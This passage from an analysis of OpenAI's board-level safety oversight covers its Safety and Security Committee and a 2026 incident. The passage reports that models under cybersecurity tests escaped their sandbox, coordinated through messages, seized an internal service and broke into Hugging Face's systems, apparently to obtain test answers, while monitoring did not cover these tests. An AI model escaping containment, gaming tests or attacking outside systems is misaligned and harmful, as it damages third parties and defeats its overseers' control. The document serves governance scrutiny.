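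OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, or its interpretation of "safety and security". The term clearly covers the release of a powerful model. It might also cover OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon, or a decision to restart a test after a security problem. If OpenAI interprets the term narrowly, managers can make many risky decisions without asking the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework does not clarify the term, because it mentions neither the restructuring nor the SSC's power to require safeguards.

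The March 2024 measures probably contributed little to the flow of information that Kolter described. OpenAI promised the SSC briefings on major releases in September 2024, and the agreements later made the committee's oversight an obligation. The March guidelines may give directors a general right to question staff, but no public evidence connects the guidelines to any of the delays. The board's election of new directors on the same day as the measures had a clearer effect, because one of those directors, Nicole Seligman, became a founding member of the SSC.

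### The Hugging Face incident

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dates the main events and shows how far knowledge of them had spread.

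| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team that observed some of this |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it | The responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of an internal service | Security staff and the leaders of the incident response |
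| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | – |
| 11–13 July | Models broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | The public, but without OpenAI's name |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its models to the attack | Executives and the response teams |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |

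OpenAI took almost eight weeks from the first observation in May to understand what was happening. It discovered the attack a week after the attack ended. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

None of the entries mentions the directors. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC knew about the earlier escapes or had any part in the decisions before the attack.

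### What management knew and what it lacked

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the problems of 5 July did not know about the models' message board or understand the significance of the messages. If that is true, management could not have warned the SSC about coordinated escapes at that point, even if it had wanted to. Nor could anyone have told the directors about the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July.

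The team that noticed the activity in May had relevant information that did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. It wrote in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the findings more bluntly, saying that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

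Months before the attack, top executives had received the two employees' warning about poor monitoring. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for dangerous behaviour. It used this on much of its training and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI now estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

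An executive could have told directors about this gap in monitoring without foreseeing the attack. One sentence in a briefing would have been enough: "We switch off several safeguards for these tests, and our monitoring software does not cover them." There is no evidence that anyone deliberately kept this from the SSC, and some executives may have mentioned it. If none did, the directors lacked information that management had.

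The warnings of 27 June and 5 July fall somewhere in between. Security staff knew that models had misused an internal service, but they treated it as a technical fault to repair. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and reported one of them to the software's maker. The tests resumed two days after the discovery. A director who heard about this on 6 July could have asked what the models had been trying to do, and whether anyone had read their messages. Those questions would have been useful, but the answers might not have arrived before the attack.

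California's attorney general has since sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack, which it calls "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet tested these allegations. The suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on the restructuring agreement. But because the Foundation is a defendant, the state could ask for records of what its directors heard.

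### A model that OpenAI never planned to release

The briefings promised to the SSC cover major releases, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A committee briefed only on models nearing launch might never have heard of the prototype.

Formally, the SSC's responsibilities extend beyond releases. The agreements also cover model development, and the Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. But in May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version that applies largely to models released outside the company. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published framework, so OpenAI has a stronger legal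 incentive to follow the narrower document.

A release also gives managers a date by which to brief directors, whereas an internal test can run for months without one. The board could solve this by, for example, requiring OpenAI to tell the SSC's chair within two days whenever a model under test reaches the internet without permission. Under that rule, the team that observed this in late May would have needed to recognise only that the models had crossed a boundary, even if it didn't understand what they were doing. Kolter could then have heard about it six weeks before the attack.

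Such a rule might also produce many reports about harmless incidents. Not For Private Gain reports that one OpenAI employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while". A monthly count, with details of the most serious cases, might therefore work better than a separate notice for each incident. If the number rose from three in April to thirty in June, directors would have reason to ask questions even if every case looked minor.

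OpenAI's new procedures deal mainly with how management detects and responds to incidents. Automated alerts now notify researchers and security engineers of dangerous behaviour. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company is also setting out which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. Management must discover problems before directors can hear about them, and these rules should help it do so sooner. But the published incident response plan does not specify how serious a problem must be before someone tells the board's Safety and Security Committee.

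### What the SSC did after the attack

OpenAI involved the committee quickly once it understood what had happened. It connected its models to the attack on 20 July, and in its first announcement the next day, OpenAI (2026) said that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on new restrictions in its research systems and their impact. These briefings may have just started, or the SSC may already have been hearing about the problems of early July.

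Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI also planned to go through the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. The technical report confirms in general terms that OpenAI's safety governance bodies reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but it does not mention any questions the directors asked or changes they demanded.

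The SSC, a committee of outside directors, was a sensible choice to oversee the review because executives had made some of the decisions that needed examining. But one question was whether the SSC itself should have known more, and its members are not neutral on that. The outside investigators did not examine that question. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the technical findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour. OpenAI left its procedures for responding to such incidents to a separate review, which was still under way in late August. That review would be the natural place to establish what the directors had heard and when.

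### Part-time directors without known staff

Critics doubt that the SSC has enough people for its work. Its members are part-time directors with no known dedicated staff. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, and by September it still had no chief executive, according to Not For Private Gain.

The contract that requires the company to provide the Foundation with staff and services is not public. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had employees dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and described it as a "grantmaking organization". He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The restructuring agreements gave the nonprofit's committee the task of checking the company's work. The committee does not need its own laboratory for this,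 but the task is difficult with only the company's own reports.

The directors may also have stopped receiving the monthly reports promised in December 2023. The Preparedness team was responsible for those reports, and according to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved the team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Another team may have taken over the reports, but OpenAI would need to confirm this.

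Lack of money does not explain the lack of staff. The Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Ten full-time analysts would cost little by comparison. They could read test results, sit in on incident reviews and talk to research teams every week. If they had spoken in June to the team that saw models on the internet, they might have reported it to the SSC without waiting for the company's leaders to recognise its importance. Their constant questions would take up engineers' time, but the company was willing to pause its largest training run, so it could presumably accept this smaller disruption.

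OpenAI's response to such criticism has consisted mainly of pointing to the SSC's role in the investigation and adding an expert to the committee.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI with human interests. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He and Kolter will be the two SSC members who observe the company's board, and neither owes a duty to its shareholders in that role.

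In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that other members of the Safety and Security Committee, the board and the company's leadership took the issue seriously, but he did not want people to see his appointment as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. He said the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

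About six weeks before the deadline, the appointment also met the requirement for a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* considers the timing closer to public relations than to proactive governance, because the appointment came amid the uproar over Hugging Face. That may be true of OpenAI's motives, but a company seeking only good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to disagree with it in public.

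Christiano can probably judge a safety report better than almost any other director, but he still needs the company to give it to him, and he also has a government job. Under the terms of the appointment, he will withdraw from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations in that job. This avoids a conflict of interest, but it also means he will not learn about OpenAI's models through the government's tests.

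### Astra and later incident disclosures

In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its next major model, Astra, might have a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra in early September, before Christiano arrived.

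A model with such abilities must count as a major release, so the SSC's rules required company leaders to brief the committee on the model's safety evaluations. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese technology report, states that the SSC had the final say on releasing Astra. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. The report is weak evidence because it is a repost on a news portal, but its description of the SSC's authority matches the restructuring agreements. It is not public whether the committee asked for any of the pauses, set conditions for the release or simply approved what management proposed.

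The SSC also had no finished written standard for judging whether the safeguards for Astra were enough. OpenAI's framework lists no safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI had promised to add some before any model reached that level, but had not done so when Not For Private Gain published its review in September. OpenAI did describe the measures it was taking for Astra, such as isolated test environments and additional monitoring, so the directors could have been well informed about them.

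*OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents in mid-September. The company has not explained when the SSC learned about them. Regular public disclosure could help directors indirectly, because someone in the company has to record each incident and judge its severity before announcing it. The SSC could ask for those records, including those of incidents OpenAI decided not to publish. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 description of its safeguards, lists incident response and disclosure among them.

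Outside assessors may become another source of information for the SSC. In November OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The pilot appears to offer much more restricted access than the employee-like access Altman had promised, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors would help directors most if they could speak to the SSC without management present, as a listed company's outside auditors do with its audit committee. After the dismissals of safety staff that autumn, the directors may need other people to tell them about problems.

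### The first annual report on the mission

OpenAI's first required annual report on its mission was due by late October 2026, if the year runs from the restructuring. No report appears to have been published as of early December, but OpenAI may be counting by calendar year, which would give it until the end of December.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain how the company informed the SSC about safety incidents as staff discovered them, and what the committee did in response. It has also asked for figures on the committee's money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology. The agreements do not explicitly require any of this, so OpenAI could satisfy them with a report on medical research and charitable grants that does not mention briefings to directors.
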